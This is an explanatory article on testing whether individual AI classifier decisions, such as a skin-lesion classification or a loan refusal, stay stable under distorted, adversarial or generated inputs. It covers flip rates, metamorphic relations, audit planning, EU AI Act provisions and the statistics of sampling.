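# Robustness checks of AI decisions: testing a classifier with distorted, adversarial and generated inputs

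## What a robustness check of an AI decision is

A robustness check tests whether an AI system's decision changes when someone alters the input. It requires only the ability to submit inputs and read the results, so people outside the company that built the system can often run one.

Suppose a clinician photographs a mole and submits the picture to a program that classifies skin lesions as benign or melanoma. The program returns "benign" with a score of 0.91. The clinician took the photo under warm light and a little from the side, and wants to know whether a slightly different photo of the same mole would have received the same answer.

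The program is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a score for each class. If there are two classes and the scores sum to one, a score of 0.91 for benign leaves 0.09 for melanoma. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. A threshold of 0.5 is common, but a missed melanoma does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, so a clinic may prefer a lower threshold for melanoma. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, built research classifiers for this task. For one collection of images, they set the threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where their main classifier matched the sensitivity of dermatologists. The clinician's photo is about 0.12 below that threshold, and this distance is its margin. The decision boundary is the set of all possible photos whose score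 is exactly at the threshold. If an altered photo lands on the other side of the boundary, the predicted class changes, which is called a flip.

In that study, 79 lesions had several pictures from the same visit, and for 24 of them (30%) the pictures fell on different sides of the threshold. Young and colleagues also rotated and mirrored the images and varied their brightness and contrast, which flipped the decision for 16 of 101 lesions. Across three sets of test images, the median change in melanoma probability was only 0.014. A change that small would not flip a decision with a margin of 0.12, but the largest changes cause the flips, and the median doesn't measure them. The rates are for research models from 2021 and do not transfer to a current product. The clinician has to test the photo in hand to learn whether its classification is robust.

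### Three sources of test inputs

Distortions are changes such as noise, blur, cropping or measurement error, which the tester picks without regard to how the classifier works. They address the clinician's question of whether ordinary variation would change the decision. What counts as ordinary depends on the setting. In one collection of smartphone photos, according to *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the pictures differ in illumination, resolution, background, viewing distance and device, so it would be sensible to vary those. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) estimate the probability that the decision changes. They model the errors that could plausibly affect a given input, draw altered inputs from that model andTcount how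 often the decision differs. That share is the flip rate. The change must also be label-preserving, meaning that the correct class stays the same. Rotating a photo of a mole preserves its label, but a photo so blurred that no dermatologist could find the lesion no longer supports any label.

Adversarial samples come out of a search. For an input x and a classifier f, an algorithm looks for the nearest input x′ that the classifier puts in another class:

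minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a measure of size that the tester fixes in advance, such as the largest change to any single pixel. The smallest value of d that produces a flip is the boundary distance. An adversarial search looks for any small change that flips the decision, however improbable that change is in practice. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, give the example of noise that people can't perceive but that makes a model label moles as malignant. The search fits such noise to particular properties of the model, although the noise usually looks random. Researchers have disagreed about how likely it is to occur by chance. Scher and Trügler trace the dispute to two early papers. One suggested that adversarial samples have extremely low probability. The other rejected that explanation and attributed them to the locally linear behaviour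 of neural networks.

Two decisions can have the same flip rate but different boundary distances. Suppose a classifier reads a single measurement whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Reading A lies 1 unit below the only nearby threshold, so the error moves it across in about 16% of cases. Reading B lies in the middle of a band, 1.41 units from the threshold on either side. The error moves it across each threshold in about 8% of cases, so B's flip rate is also about 16%, although its boundary distance is 41% larger. Scher and Trügler make the same argument with curved boundaries in two dimensions. On two small datasets, they found that the two measures ranked the test inputs in partly different orders.

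Generated samples are inputs created or edited by a generative model, a model that produces new images or text. They are used to find out which meaningful attributes the decision depends on. Suppose the clinician's photo shows a surgeon's ink marks around the mole. Young and colleagues cite earlier work in which such marks lowered a classifier's specificity, so that it mistook more benign lesions for melanomas. An image generator could redraw the mole without the ink, or keep the ink and make the mole's border ragged. Removing the ink should not change the decision, but a more ragged border is a warning sign and should raise the melanoma score. The generator may also alter other things, so someone has to check for that before interpreting the result.

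These sources can overlap. *A.I. Robustness*, a survey by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), lists several methods that use generative networks to produce adversarial samples. How to interpret a test therefore depends on its purpose. A search for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision gives a distance to the decision boundary, regardless of how the input was produced.

### One decision and the whole classifier

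A decision-level check concerns a single output, such as the classification of one photo or one applicant. A model-level evaluation runs the classifier on many inputs and reports an average or a worst case. The 16 flips among 101 lesions are a model-level result. A clinician who used the same classifier on similar patients could treat them as a base rate, but still wouldn't know whether the classification of the mole in question would flip.

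Scher and Trügler describe a case in which only the single decision matters. An insurer's classifier rejects an applicant, who contests the rejection. Good average performance on last year's applicants would be a weak defence. The insurer would rather show that the decision would have been the same had the applicant's details been slightly different. It could also check every decision beforehand and send a human assessor any that slight changes in the details would alter.

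High accuracy on a test set does not replace a robustness check. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) describes a toy classifier of points in a plane that is over 90% accurate on test data from the same distribution as its training data. When the classifier labels four new points, two of the predictions are not trustworthy.

Model-level measures of robustness can also hide flips. One common measure, which Ben Braiek and Khomh call the robustness score, divides accuracy on altered inputs by accuracy on the originals. Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 80 of 100 photos, each of a different patient. After a change in brightness, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Accuracy is still 80%, so the robustness score is a perfect 1.0, even though 20 patients would have received a different answer. Decision-level checks amount to a model-level evaluation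 only if the inputs are a fair sample of those the classifier will receive in use.

### Accuracy, calibration and trustworthiness

A decision can be stable and still be wrong. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) gives the extreme case of a constant function, which is always robust. A program that called every lesion benign would pass any rotation test and miss every melanoma. For this reason Young and colleagues sort their lesions into four groups: consistently correct, consistently wrong, correct on the original but wrong on some altered version, and wrong on the original but correct on some altered version. The clinician sees only whether the answer holds, and needs a biopsy or other evidence to tell the consistently correct cases from the consistently wrong ones. The correct class may also be missing from the classifier's options. When the same researchers showed their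 classifier two kinds of keratosis, skin conditions absent from its training data, it labelled some of them melanoma with about the same confidence as it had for real melanomas. Such a lesion could keep its label under every rotation even though neither available class fits.

A classifier's scores are well calibrated if the decisions it makes with 90% confidence turn out correct 90% of the time. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that the mole is benign only if the classifier is well calibrated. Young and colleagues adjusted their main classifier for calibration and expected 90.7% accuracy on their teledermatology images, but they observed 77.2%. Calibration describes groups of decisions, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still give two photos of one mole very different scores. A robustness check also cannot fix poor calibration, since a decision may hold under every brightness setting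 while its score remains far too high.

Trustworthiness is broader than all of these. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, places robustness within "valid and reliable", one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other six cover safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. An insurer's classifier could be perfectly stable and still discriminate. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as distinct requirements for high-risk systems. It covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies separately from attacks, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks. These requirements apply to the whole system, so a check of one decision could at most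 contribute evidence that the system meets them.

### "Robustness" and "reliability" in the literature

Authors use both words in several senses. Tocchetti and colleagues systematically analysed 560 papers and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined". NIST treats it as a synonym of generalizability, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including uses nobody anticipated. Ben Braiek and Khomh object to leaving the circumstances open. They call a model robust if a specified domain of input changes does not push its performance below a permitted tolerance, and they expect a stricter tolerance for clinical decision support than for a spam filter. *Robustness quantification* (2025) measures the robustness of single predictions by perturbing the probability distribution from which the classifier derives its answer, rather than the input.

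The meaning of "reliability" varies even more. Scher and Trügler mention a draft NIST taxonomy in which it meant sensitivity to small input changes, which they call robustness. In measurement theory, which *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) draws on, test-retest reliability is the consistency of scores when a test is repeated; the repeated photos of a single mole come close to that. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety, and leave adversarial attacks out of their measurements. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, start from engineering practice, where reliability means performing an intended function for a stated period under stated conditions,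 and add that average benchmark accuracy does not establish it.

In the narrow sense used here, a decision is robust to a stated set of label-preserving changes if those changes do not flip it, or flip it no more often than a stated rate. Reliability, in the engineering sense of Pan, Hong and Xie, is a property of the whole system in use. An unreliable system can therefore make a robust decision about the clinician's photo.

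### Who runs a check

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations of AI, divides users into technical and non-technical, with the second group including both laypersons and experts in other fields, such as doctors, judges and bankers. What a person can do with a robustness check depends on their technical knowledge and their relation to the decision.

The professional who acts on the output has little time and usually can't see the model's internals, but can often collect a new real input, which is a better test than any simulation. A clinician, for example, can take another photo. The person subject to the decision may have the least access to the model despite having the most at stake. A rejected insurance applicant normally cannot submit variants of the application and depends on the insurer to run them. An auditor examines many decisions, frequently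 with black-box access, which means submitting inputs and reading outputs without seeing inside the model. Developers can inspect the model's internals, trace a changed decision back to the training data and retrain the model.

Users can have different questions about the same output. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a house seller uses the explanation of a predicted price to learn how to raise that price, while an estate agent uses the explanation to learn why the prediction differs from her own estimate.

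### How a check differs from a heat map

Many AI tools attach an explanation to their output. For images this is often a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions of a picture by their influence on the score for a class. It can show that the score depended more on the ink marks than on the mole. But it describes only the photo as submitted. Even a map that highlights the mole and not the surrounding skin doesn't show whether the decision would flip if the photo were rotated by ten degrees.

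In a robustness check, a user such as the clinician chooses a change, submits the new photo and sees the new decision. Some methods for computing heat maps also alter the input, by perturbing parts of it and recording the effect, but they do this internally and condense the results into a single picture. The user neither chooses the changes nor sees the resulting decisions.

A counterfactual example, a ready-made altered input that would have received a different decision, falls between an explanation and a robustness check. It is a static explanation when printed, but becomes part of a check once the user can modify and resubmit it. Jin and colleagues count it among twelve forms of explanation that people without technical training can understand. Scher and Trügler use the term interchangeably with "adversarial sample" because both are found by solving the same minimisation problem.

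These checks suit the way people ask for explanations. Jin and colleagues report, from earlier research, that people tend to look for causes by asking what the prediction would have been if certain features of the input had been different. The clinician who wonders about the warm light can correct the colours or change the lamp and see whether the prediction changes. The check covers only the changes someone thought to try, whereas a heat map covers every region of the picture, but only that one picture.

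## Planning the check: question, access and expected result

Before submitting any input, the tester writes down what she will change and which results would count as a failure. Otherwise, she can excuse almost any outcome. For example, if the mole classifier returns "melanoma" for a darker version of the clinician's photo, she may dismiss the photo as unrealistic, even though she might have counted a result of "benign" as evidence of robustness.

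### Steps before the first test

1. State the worry in one sentence. The clinician's worry is that the warm lamp in her examination room made the mole look more harmless than it is.
2. Choose changes that bear on the worry. Colour temperature and brightness do. Rotation is easy to try, but a pass under rotation would tell her nothing about the lamp.
3. Write down the expected result of each change: the decision should stay, move in a stated direction, or flip. A different lamp should leave the classification as it is.
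4. Set the range of severity. If the lamps in the clinic run from 2,700 to 5,000 kelvin, a photo with the strong blue cast of 10,000 kelvin has no bearing on her case.
5. Fix the pass rule, including the number of test inputs. She might take two photos under each of five lamps and require all ten to stay below the melanoma threshold of 20.9%.
6. Decide what a failure will lead to. She might refer the patient if any of the ten photos crosses the threshold. If no result would alter what she does next, she has no reason to run the test.

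A concern about an attacker must be described in more detail than a concern about lighting. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) ask for a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer, and the capabilities include the size and type of change the attacker can make. Without these limits, a tester would have to assume that an attacker can alter the input in any way, and could not make any statement about robustness.

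The range of severity should come from a record of how real inputs vary. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) recommends an inventory of such variation for medical AI, with examples including differences between devices, operator fatigue, movement during a scan, and the poorer data that emergency units collect at busy times. The range also has to stay within the system's intended use. If the vendor supports only certain cameras, a failure on a photo from another camera shows that the clinic should not use that camera, but it does not show that the classifier fails to meet its specification.

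When the tester draws test inputs at random, the pass rule has to allow for chance failures. Suppose a decision is as robust as the tester requires, but each of five independent tests still has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A tester who plans to act on a single failure should therefore require stronger evidence before counting a test as failed, or decide beforehand to repeat any failed test with fresh inputs.

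### The expected result when nobody knows the correct class

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the correct output. The clinician can't do that, because she consulted the classifier to find out whether the mole is a melanoma. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any source of correct answers.

Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a relation between two outputs. Consider a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 1.3, but the sine of x always equals the sine of π − x, so a tester can submit both numbers and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. The rule that links the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. For a classifier f with a score s, and a change T that turns the input x into T(x), three relations cover most checks:

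- The decision should stay: f(T(x)) = f(x). A slightly brighter photo of the same mole should receive the same classification.
- The score should move one way, or at least not move the other way: s(T(x)) ≥ s(x). If T raises an applicant's income and leaves everything else alone, the credit score should not fall.
- The decision should flip: f(T(x)) ≠ f(x). If the classifier calls a photo "melanoma" and an editor then removes the lesion and leaves only healthy skin, "melanoma" can no longer be right.

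CheckList, a method for testing language models, uses the first two under the names invariance and directional expectation.

A broken relation reveals an error even when the correct class is unknown. If brightening the photo doesn't change the correct class, but the classifier returns "benign" for one version and "melanoma" for the other, one of the two answers must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. If both versions get the same answer, that answer may still be wrong. The third relation is useful because a classifier that ignores the lesion can pass every brightness test. If it still returns "melanoma" after the lesion is removed, it must be relying on something else in the picture, such as a ruler or ink on the skin.

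Unlike the sine rule, relations about people and money depend on judgement. A lender would normally accept that a higher income should not lower an applicant's score, but a classifier that also screens for fraud might reasonably lower the score of a trainee who reports a surgeon's salary. The tester should agree each relation, and the range over which it holds, with someone who knows the field.

A change that alters the true class produces a false alarm. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a tester who expects the decision to stay the same will count the flip as a failure, although the classifier read both digits correctly. In medicine the error is harder to spot. Suppose the clinician blurs her photo in 20 different ways and the decision flips on four of them, a flip rate of 20%. A dermatologist then examines the blurred photos without seeing the classifier's answers, and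 finds that three no longer show the border of the mole. If those three are among the four flips, the decision flipped on only one of the 17 valid photos, or about 6%. The dermatologist should examine all 20 photos, because checking only the four that flipped could remove false alarms but would miss any invalid photos among the passes. Generated samples need the same inspection.

### A worked plan for a refused loan

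Suppose a 34-year-old nurse applies for a loan of €12,000. She earns €2,400 a month and has been in her job for three years. The lender's classifier gives her an approval score of 0.46, below the threshold of 0.50, and the lender refuses the loan. In the refusal letter, the lender cites a missed payment from 2024 and says she would otherwise have qualified. She believes the refusal depended on how a clerk entered her details. An auditor who can submit applications and read the scores might plan these five changes.

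| Change | Allowed range | Expected result | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the income from another recent payslip | €2,360 to €2,440, in steps of €10 | Decision stays | Refused at all nine values |
| Reword the job title | "Nurse", "staff nurse", "registered nurse", "hospital nurse" | Decision stays | Refused for all four titles, each score within 0.02 of 0.46 |
| Raise the monthly income | €2,400 to €2,880, in steps of €120 | Approval score does not fall | No score lower than the one at the step before |
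| Lengthen the time in the present job | 3 to 10 years, in steps of one year | Approval score does not fall | No score lower than the one at the step before |
| Delete the missed payment | One record | Decision flips | Score of at least 0.50 |

The first two changes test her complaint. The lender accepts any recent payslip as proof of income, so the choice of payslip should not decide the outcome. If either change reverses the decision, that would be a finding in her favour, because an equally valid version of her application would have succeeded. The last row tests the statement in the lender's letter that she would have qualified without the missed payment. If the score stays below 0.50 when the missed payment is removed, that statement is false, at least for this classifier.

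The plan leaves out impossible combinations of features. If the auditor extended the time in the job to 25 years, for example, a 34-year-old would have started at the age of nine. No real applicant has that record, so nobody can say what score it deserves, and the training data probably contained nothing like it. A strange score would show how the classifier handles impossible inputs, but not whether it treated the nurse consistently. Some systems reject such an application before it reaches the classifier. Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend detecting inputs far from the training data to mark out where a model's predictions are usable, and the same detectors could screen test inputs.

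Less obvious contradictions arise when one fact appears in several fields. If the form also asks for annual income, the nurse's entry is €28,800. An auditor who raises the monthly figure to €2,880 also has to raise the annual figure to €34,560. Otherwise the test input describes someone with two different incomes, and the contradiction might justify a lower score.

### Kinds of access

The auditor in this example can read scores. With only labels, the income test would be almost useless. The nurse has already been refused, so five refusals in a row would count as a pass even if her score had dropped from 0.46 to 0.30. The auditor could lower her income instead, since an approval would then break the relation and be visible from the label alone. Label-only access works well for relations in which the decision should stay the same or flip, but it doesn't show how close a decision came to flipping.

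Scores show the margin and any changes too small to flip the decision. They also reduce the number of queries a search needs, because the tester can see whether a change to the input moves it closer to the decision boundary. Their usefulness depends on how many decimal places the system returns. If it rounds both 0.464 and 0.456 to 0.46, the tester can't see a fall from one to the other.

A gradient lists how fast the score rises or falls when each input value changes slightly. For a photo, it gives the best direction for changing all the pixels at once, which makes the search for adversarial samples far more efficient. To compute it exactly, the tester needs access to the model's internals, called white-box access. Mercolli and colleagues consider this unlikely in medicine, because vendors of commercial software usually disclose little to their customers. They add that testers with black-box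 access, who can't see the internals, differ in what else they can see, and some have the predicted probabilities or the training data.

With a full copy of the model, testers can run unlimited tests without sending personal data to the operator, and the copy doesn't change when the operator updates the live system. Testers who can't get a copy sometimes train an imitation on the original's answers. Mercolli and colleagues report that adversarial samples built for one model often work reasonably well on others, so testers can use an imitation to find promising inputs. They still have to submit those inputs to the original, because an input that changes the imitation's decision may not change the original's.

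### Testing the system that made the decision

Preprocessing software usually crops, resizes or recodes a photo before it reaches the classifier. A test that skips this step can overstate or understate the classifier's robustness. Suppose the clinician's photo is 3,000 pixels wide and the app shrinks it to 300 by averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. If the photo has random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels, averaging each block of 100 pixels reduces that standard deviation to 2. A tester who adds the original noise directly to the small image would be testing noise ten times as strong as the classifier receives in use.

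Preprocessing can hide a difference or enlarge it. If the lender sorts incomes into bands of €500, every payslip between €2,360 and €2,440 falls into the band from €2,000 to €2,499, and the nurse's first test is certain to pass. For an applicant with payslips of €2,490 and €2,510, a difference of €20 would change the band. An auditor with a copy of the classifier but not of the banding step would miss both effects. Mercolli and colleagues observe that faulty outcomes in clinics often come from the workflow rather than a technical failure, and they want the threat model to cover the whole process.

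The model version matters because operators retrain and replace their models. Lekadir and colleagues recommend periodic audits of medical AI, followed by updates where necessary, so a check run in October may test a different model from the one that made the decision in June. The threshold may have changed too. The tester should therefore first submit the original input unchanged. If the nurse's application no longer scores 0.46, the auditor can't attribute later differences in the score to the altered details and should ask the lender for the earlier version. A matching score suggests that the version is the same but doesn't prove it. Submitting the original several times also shows whether the system gives different answers to the same input.

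### Who may submit test inputs

Some companies let customers vary the input before they commit. The design studio IF lists this as "decision testing" in a catalogue of design patterns. In its example, someone buying car insurance tries out different parking places and sees how each one changes the price. The customer needs no technical knowledge and doesn't have to enter real personal data. IF warns that people may invent their own theories of why the result changed, and that they may use the tool to find false answers that lower the price. The second risk gives a lender a reason to refuse open access, but a weaker one when an auditor tests a decision that the lender has already made. IF advises combining the pattern with a way to give feedback or get support when a result looks wrong.

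If the company refuses, none of the three relevant articles of the European Union's AI Act gives an affected person the right to submit test inputs. Article 14, on human oversight, obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it. A function for varying the input could help a provider meet that duty, but the article doesn't require one, and the function would serve the overseer, not the applicant. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of robustness.

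Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets an affected person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The nurse could ask why the lender refused her. She could also ask the lender to run her application with another payslip, but the article does not oblige the lender to do so.

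The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed much of this. Articles 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment systems, according to the National Law Review. For systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit both articles for some of these products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

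It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus did not amend it, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. On that reading, the right to an explanation is already in force. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. It could also cite the transitional rule, under which the Act binds operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The nurse should not count on Article 86 until a court or regulator has settled these points.

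Article 77 comes closer to granting a power to test, but only to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the amended text, these bodies request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems on the market. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether an infringement has occurred, they can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system. An applicant who suspects discrimination can bring her case to such a body, which decides whether to ask for a test.

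### What standards and guidelines ask for

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods and sets no requirements. Its typical workflow starts with stated robustness goals and a test plan. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs. For the nurse's application, a proof could cover every income between €2,360 and €2,440, whereas the auditor's plan covers nine values. The proof would require access to the model's internals, and the series would not apply if the lender used a points-based scorecard instead of a neural network.

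FUTURE-AI is a consensus guideline for medical AI by 117 experts from 50 countries. Its three recommendations on robustness, addressed mainly to developers, are to list the sources of variation at the design stage, train on data that represent them, and evaluate the tool under conditions that reflect them. The experts rated all three as highly recommended for both research prototypes and tools ready for use. For the evaluation, Lekadir and colleagues suggest repeated measurements of the same patients, data from several manufacturers' devices, artificial noise and blur, and different technicians or annotators. Their practical examples include a numerical range for fairness but none for robustness, so the developer still has to decide what counts as a pass.

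Some of the experts wanted a recommendation to test every tool against adversarial attacks, but many regarded such attacks as a cybersecurity matter, and the final list has no separate recommendation for them. Mercolli and colleagues argue that adversarial samples are useful even where nobody has a motive to attack, because they show how a system behaves in the worst case, which a hospital needs to know for its risk analysis. They want vendors to document the threat model, the robustness tests and the measures they used, and hospitals to keep enough in-house expertise to run their own quality assurance.

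## Distorting images and measurements

A distortion check estimates a decision's flip rate, which is how often the decision changes across randomly altered copies of the input. The result depends on how well the tester has described the input's ordinary variation, so that description deserves the most care.

### Estimating the flip rate

Let x be the original input, f the classifier, and pₓ a probability distribution over the inputs x′ that could have arisen instead of x. The flip rate is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 if the class changed and 0 if it did not:

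flip rate(x) = E[1{f(x′) ≠ f(x)}], with x′ drawn from pₓ

Scher and Trügler define this probability for single predictions and call one minus the probability "real-world-robustness". Their printed formula divides by the integral of the indicator, apparently by mistake, since the probabilities in pₓ already sum to one and the expectation needs no divisor. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, writes the stable share as a plain expectation and averages it over all the inputs a classifier receives to get a figure for the whole model.

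The definition of the flip rate does not use the correct class, so an organisation can compute the rate on the day it makes the decision. Suppose the classifier used by the insurer in Scher and Trügler's example rejects anyone with a systolic blood pressure above 140, and an applicant's reading was 144. If a second reading would differ from the first by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 8, the second reading would be 140 or below in about 31% of cases, so the insurer could not honestly call the rejection robust. For an applicant with a reading of 170, the flip rate would be about 0.01%.

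Most classifiers use too many features for a calculation by hand, so the tester has to draw samples from a model of the variation. It helps to base this model on the causes of the variation. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces common distortions of medical images to their causes: low light or sensor errors produce noise, patient movement produces motion blur, and lossy compression produces JPEG artefacts. For numerical measurements, Scher and Trügler suggest a normal distribution with a covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which errors tend to occur together. For categories, they use a table of probabilities that one entry appears in place of another, such as "employed" for "self-employed".

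The distribution may differ from one input to the next. A temperature sensor may be noisier at high temperatures, and a percentage of a whole can't be distorted past 100. If no formula fits, a short program can generate the copies. For the photo of the mole, it could pick one of the clinic's lamps at random, tint the photo to match and add the slight blur of a hand-held phone. Suppose a technician writes this program for the clinician and submits 100 copies, and the classifier returns "benign" for 94 and "melanoma" for six. The observed flip rate is then 6%.

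### How many copies to draw

Another 100 copies would probably give a slightly different number of flips. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true flip rates that are compatible with the observed rate. For six flips in 100 draws, the 95% interval runs from 2.2% to 12.6%. If the true rate were 2.2%, six or more flips would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 12.6%, six or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

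A run without any flips does not prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flip in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flips | Draws | Observed flip rate | True flip rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | at most 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | at most 1.0% |
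| 6 | 100 | 6% | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| 60 | 1,000 | 6% | 4.6% to 7.7% |

When there are no flips, dividing 3 by the number of copies gives nearly the same upper bound. A tester therefore needs almost 3,000 copies without a flip to show the flip rate is below 0.1%. Zhao lists several methods that estimate such small probabilities more efficiently. One of them, adaptive multi-level splitting, reaches rare flips in stages by keeping the copies that come closest to a flip and varying them further.

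Some researchers use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), which certifies a prediction by repeatedly adding random noise to one input, allows either. Hoeffding's inequality also works for averages of scores, but it gives a wider interval for counts. For six flips in 100 draws, the interval runs from 0% to 19.6%.

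All these figures assume independent draws. If the clinician takes ten photos and the technician makes 30 noisy versions of each, they have 300 images but only ten independent samples of lighting and camera angle. If lighting is what flips the decision, the upper bound on the flip rate after seeing no flips is closer to 26% than to 1%.

A bound on the flip rate holds only for the distribution the tester drew the distorted copies from. Suppose a measurement lies 2 units below a threshold, and the tester assumes an error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. With 10,000 draws, she would report a flip rate of about 2.3% and an interval of roughly 2.0% to 2.6%. If the instrument's real standard deviation is 2 units, the true flip rate is about 16%. More draws would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, so it would be more useful to measure the instrument's error.

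Random sampling can estimate the flip rate even for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. The width of the interval depends on the number of draws and the rate itself, so 300 draws without a flip give the same 1% upper bound for a photo with a million pixels as for a single blood pressure reading. Scher and Trügler warn that random sampling is "bound to fail" in many dimensions because nobody can draw enough samples to explore the whole region around the input, but that is too pessimistic if the tester only wants the flip rate. Having many dimensions does make it harder to describe the variation realistically. A random sample can also miss a small region of flips, which only a search for adversarial samples would be likely to find.

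### Why distance to the boundary is not enough

Some researchers have proposed the boundary distance, the distance to the nearest counterfactual, as a general measure of robustness. Scher and Trügler argue that it cannot measure robustness to chance variation because it depends only on the nearest crossing point.

One example is a rule that accepts a case only if two measurements both exceed their limits. If an accepted case is 1 unit above each limit, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 unit, each measurement stays above its limit 84% of the time. Both do so 71% of the time, so the flip rate is 29%. A case that is 1 unit above one limit and far above the other has a flip rate of only 16%, even though it is the same distance from the boundary.

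The errors may also be larger in some directions than in others. If a case lies 1 unit from a straight boundary, the flip rate is 2.3% when the error across that boundary has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and 31% when the standard deviation is 2 units. A tester could distinguish these two cases by calculating how probable the nearest counterfactual is. This would not distinguish the pair in the previous example, because their nearest counterfactuals are equally probable.

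Scher and Trügler compared the flip rate and the distance on three datasets to see how much this matters for trained classifiers. For the Iris dataset of flower measurements, which they reduced to two classes, they trained ten small decision trees that vote on the answer. For the Ionosphere dataset of radar signals, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 32 numerical features. They drew 10,000 altered copies around every test point and repeated the procedure 20 times. The results of any two runs had a correlation above 0.999, so sampling error cannot explain why the two measures ranked the points differently.

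Many points had flip rates close to zero even though their distances from the boundary varied widely, because once a point is far enough away, moving it further barely changes the risk of a flip. When the researchers changed how the errors in different features were correlated, while keeping the total variance the same, the flip rates changed for Iris but hardly at all for Ionosphere. They had invented the error sizes for both datasets, so these experiments compare the two measures but don't show how robust either classifier would be in use.

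The third experiment used real information about errors in the inputs. Scher and Trügler trained a neural network to predict whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, would be above or below 10 km. The inputs were ten weather variables from the nearest point of ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather on a 25 by 25 km grid. For every time step, ERA5 includes a best estimate and ten alternative versions of the weather. Scher and Trügler used the spread of those ten versions to compute how uncertain each variable was at that hour and which variables had correlated errors. They trained the network on the first two of every four weeks of hourly data from 2022, validated it on the third and tested it on the fourth.

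The flip rate was almost zero for many test points and never exceeded 50%. A forecaster could have trusted that most predictions did not depend on the exact weather data and picked out the few that did. She could not have learned this from the distance to the boundary, because it is not a probability.

Scher and Trügler point out that a flip rate can exceed 50%. With a single straight boundary and symmetrical errors, the rate is at most 50%, since at least half of the copies land on the original side. It can be higher if the input lies in a narrow band. For an input in the middle of a band 1 unit wide, an error with a standard deviation of 1 unit flips the decision 62% of the time, which means that most plausible versions of the input would have received a different answer.

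### Severity curves and the first benchmarks

If the tester doesn't know how strong the distortion is in practice, she can estimate the flip rate at several strengths and plot the results as a severity curve. For the measurement that lies 2 units from its threshold, an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 units gives a flip rate of less than 0.01%, and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4 units give 2.3%, 16% and 31%. The tester finds the strength at which the flip rate passes her tolerance and compares it with the conditions in which the system works. If she tolerates 5%, the decision is robust to errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit but not 2.

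Errors do not always increase with the strength of a distortion. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which moderately degraded images sometimes raised the accuracy of models that answer questions about pictures. A tester who tries only the strongest distortion could therefore miss a decision that flips at a milder one.

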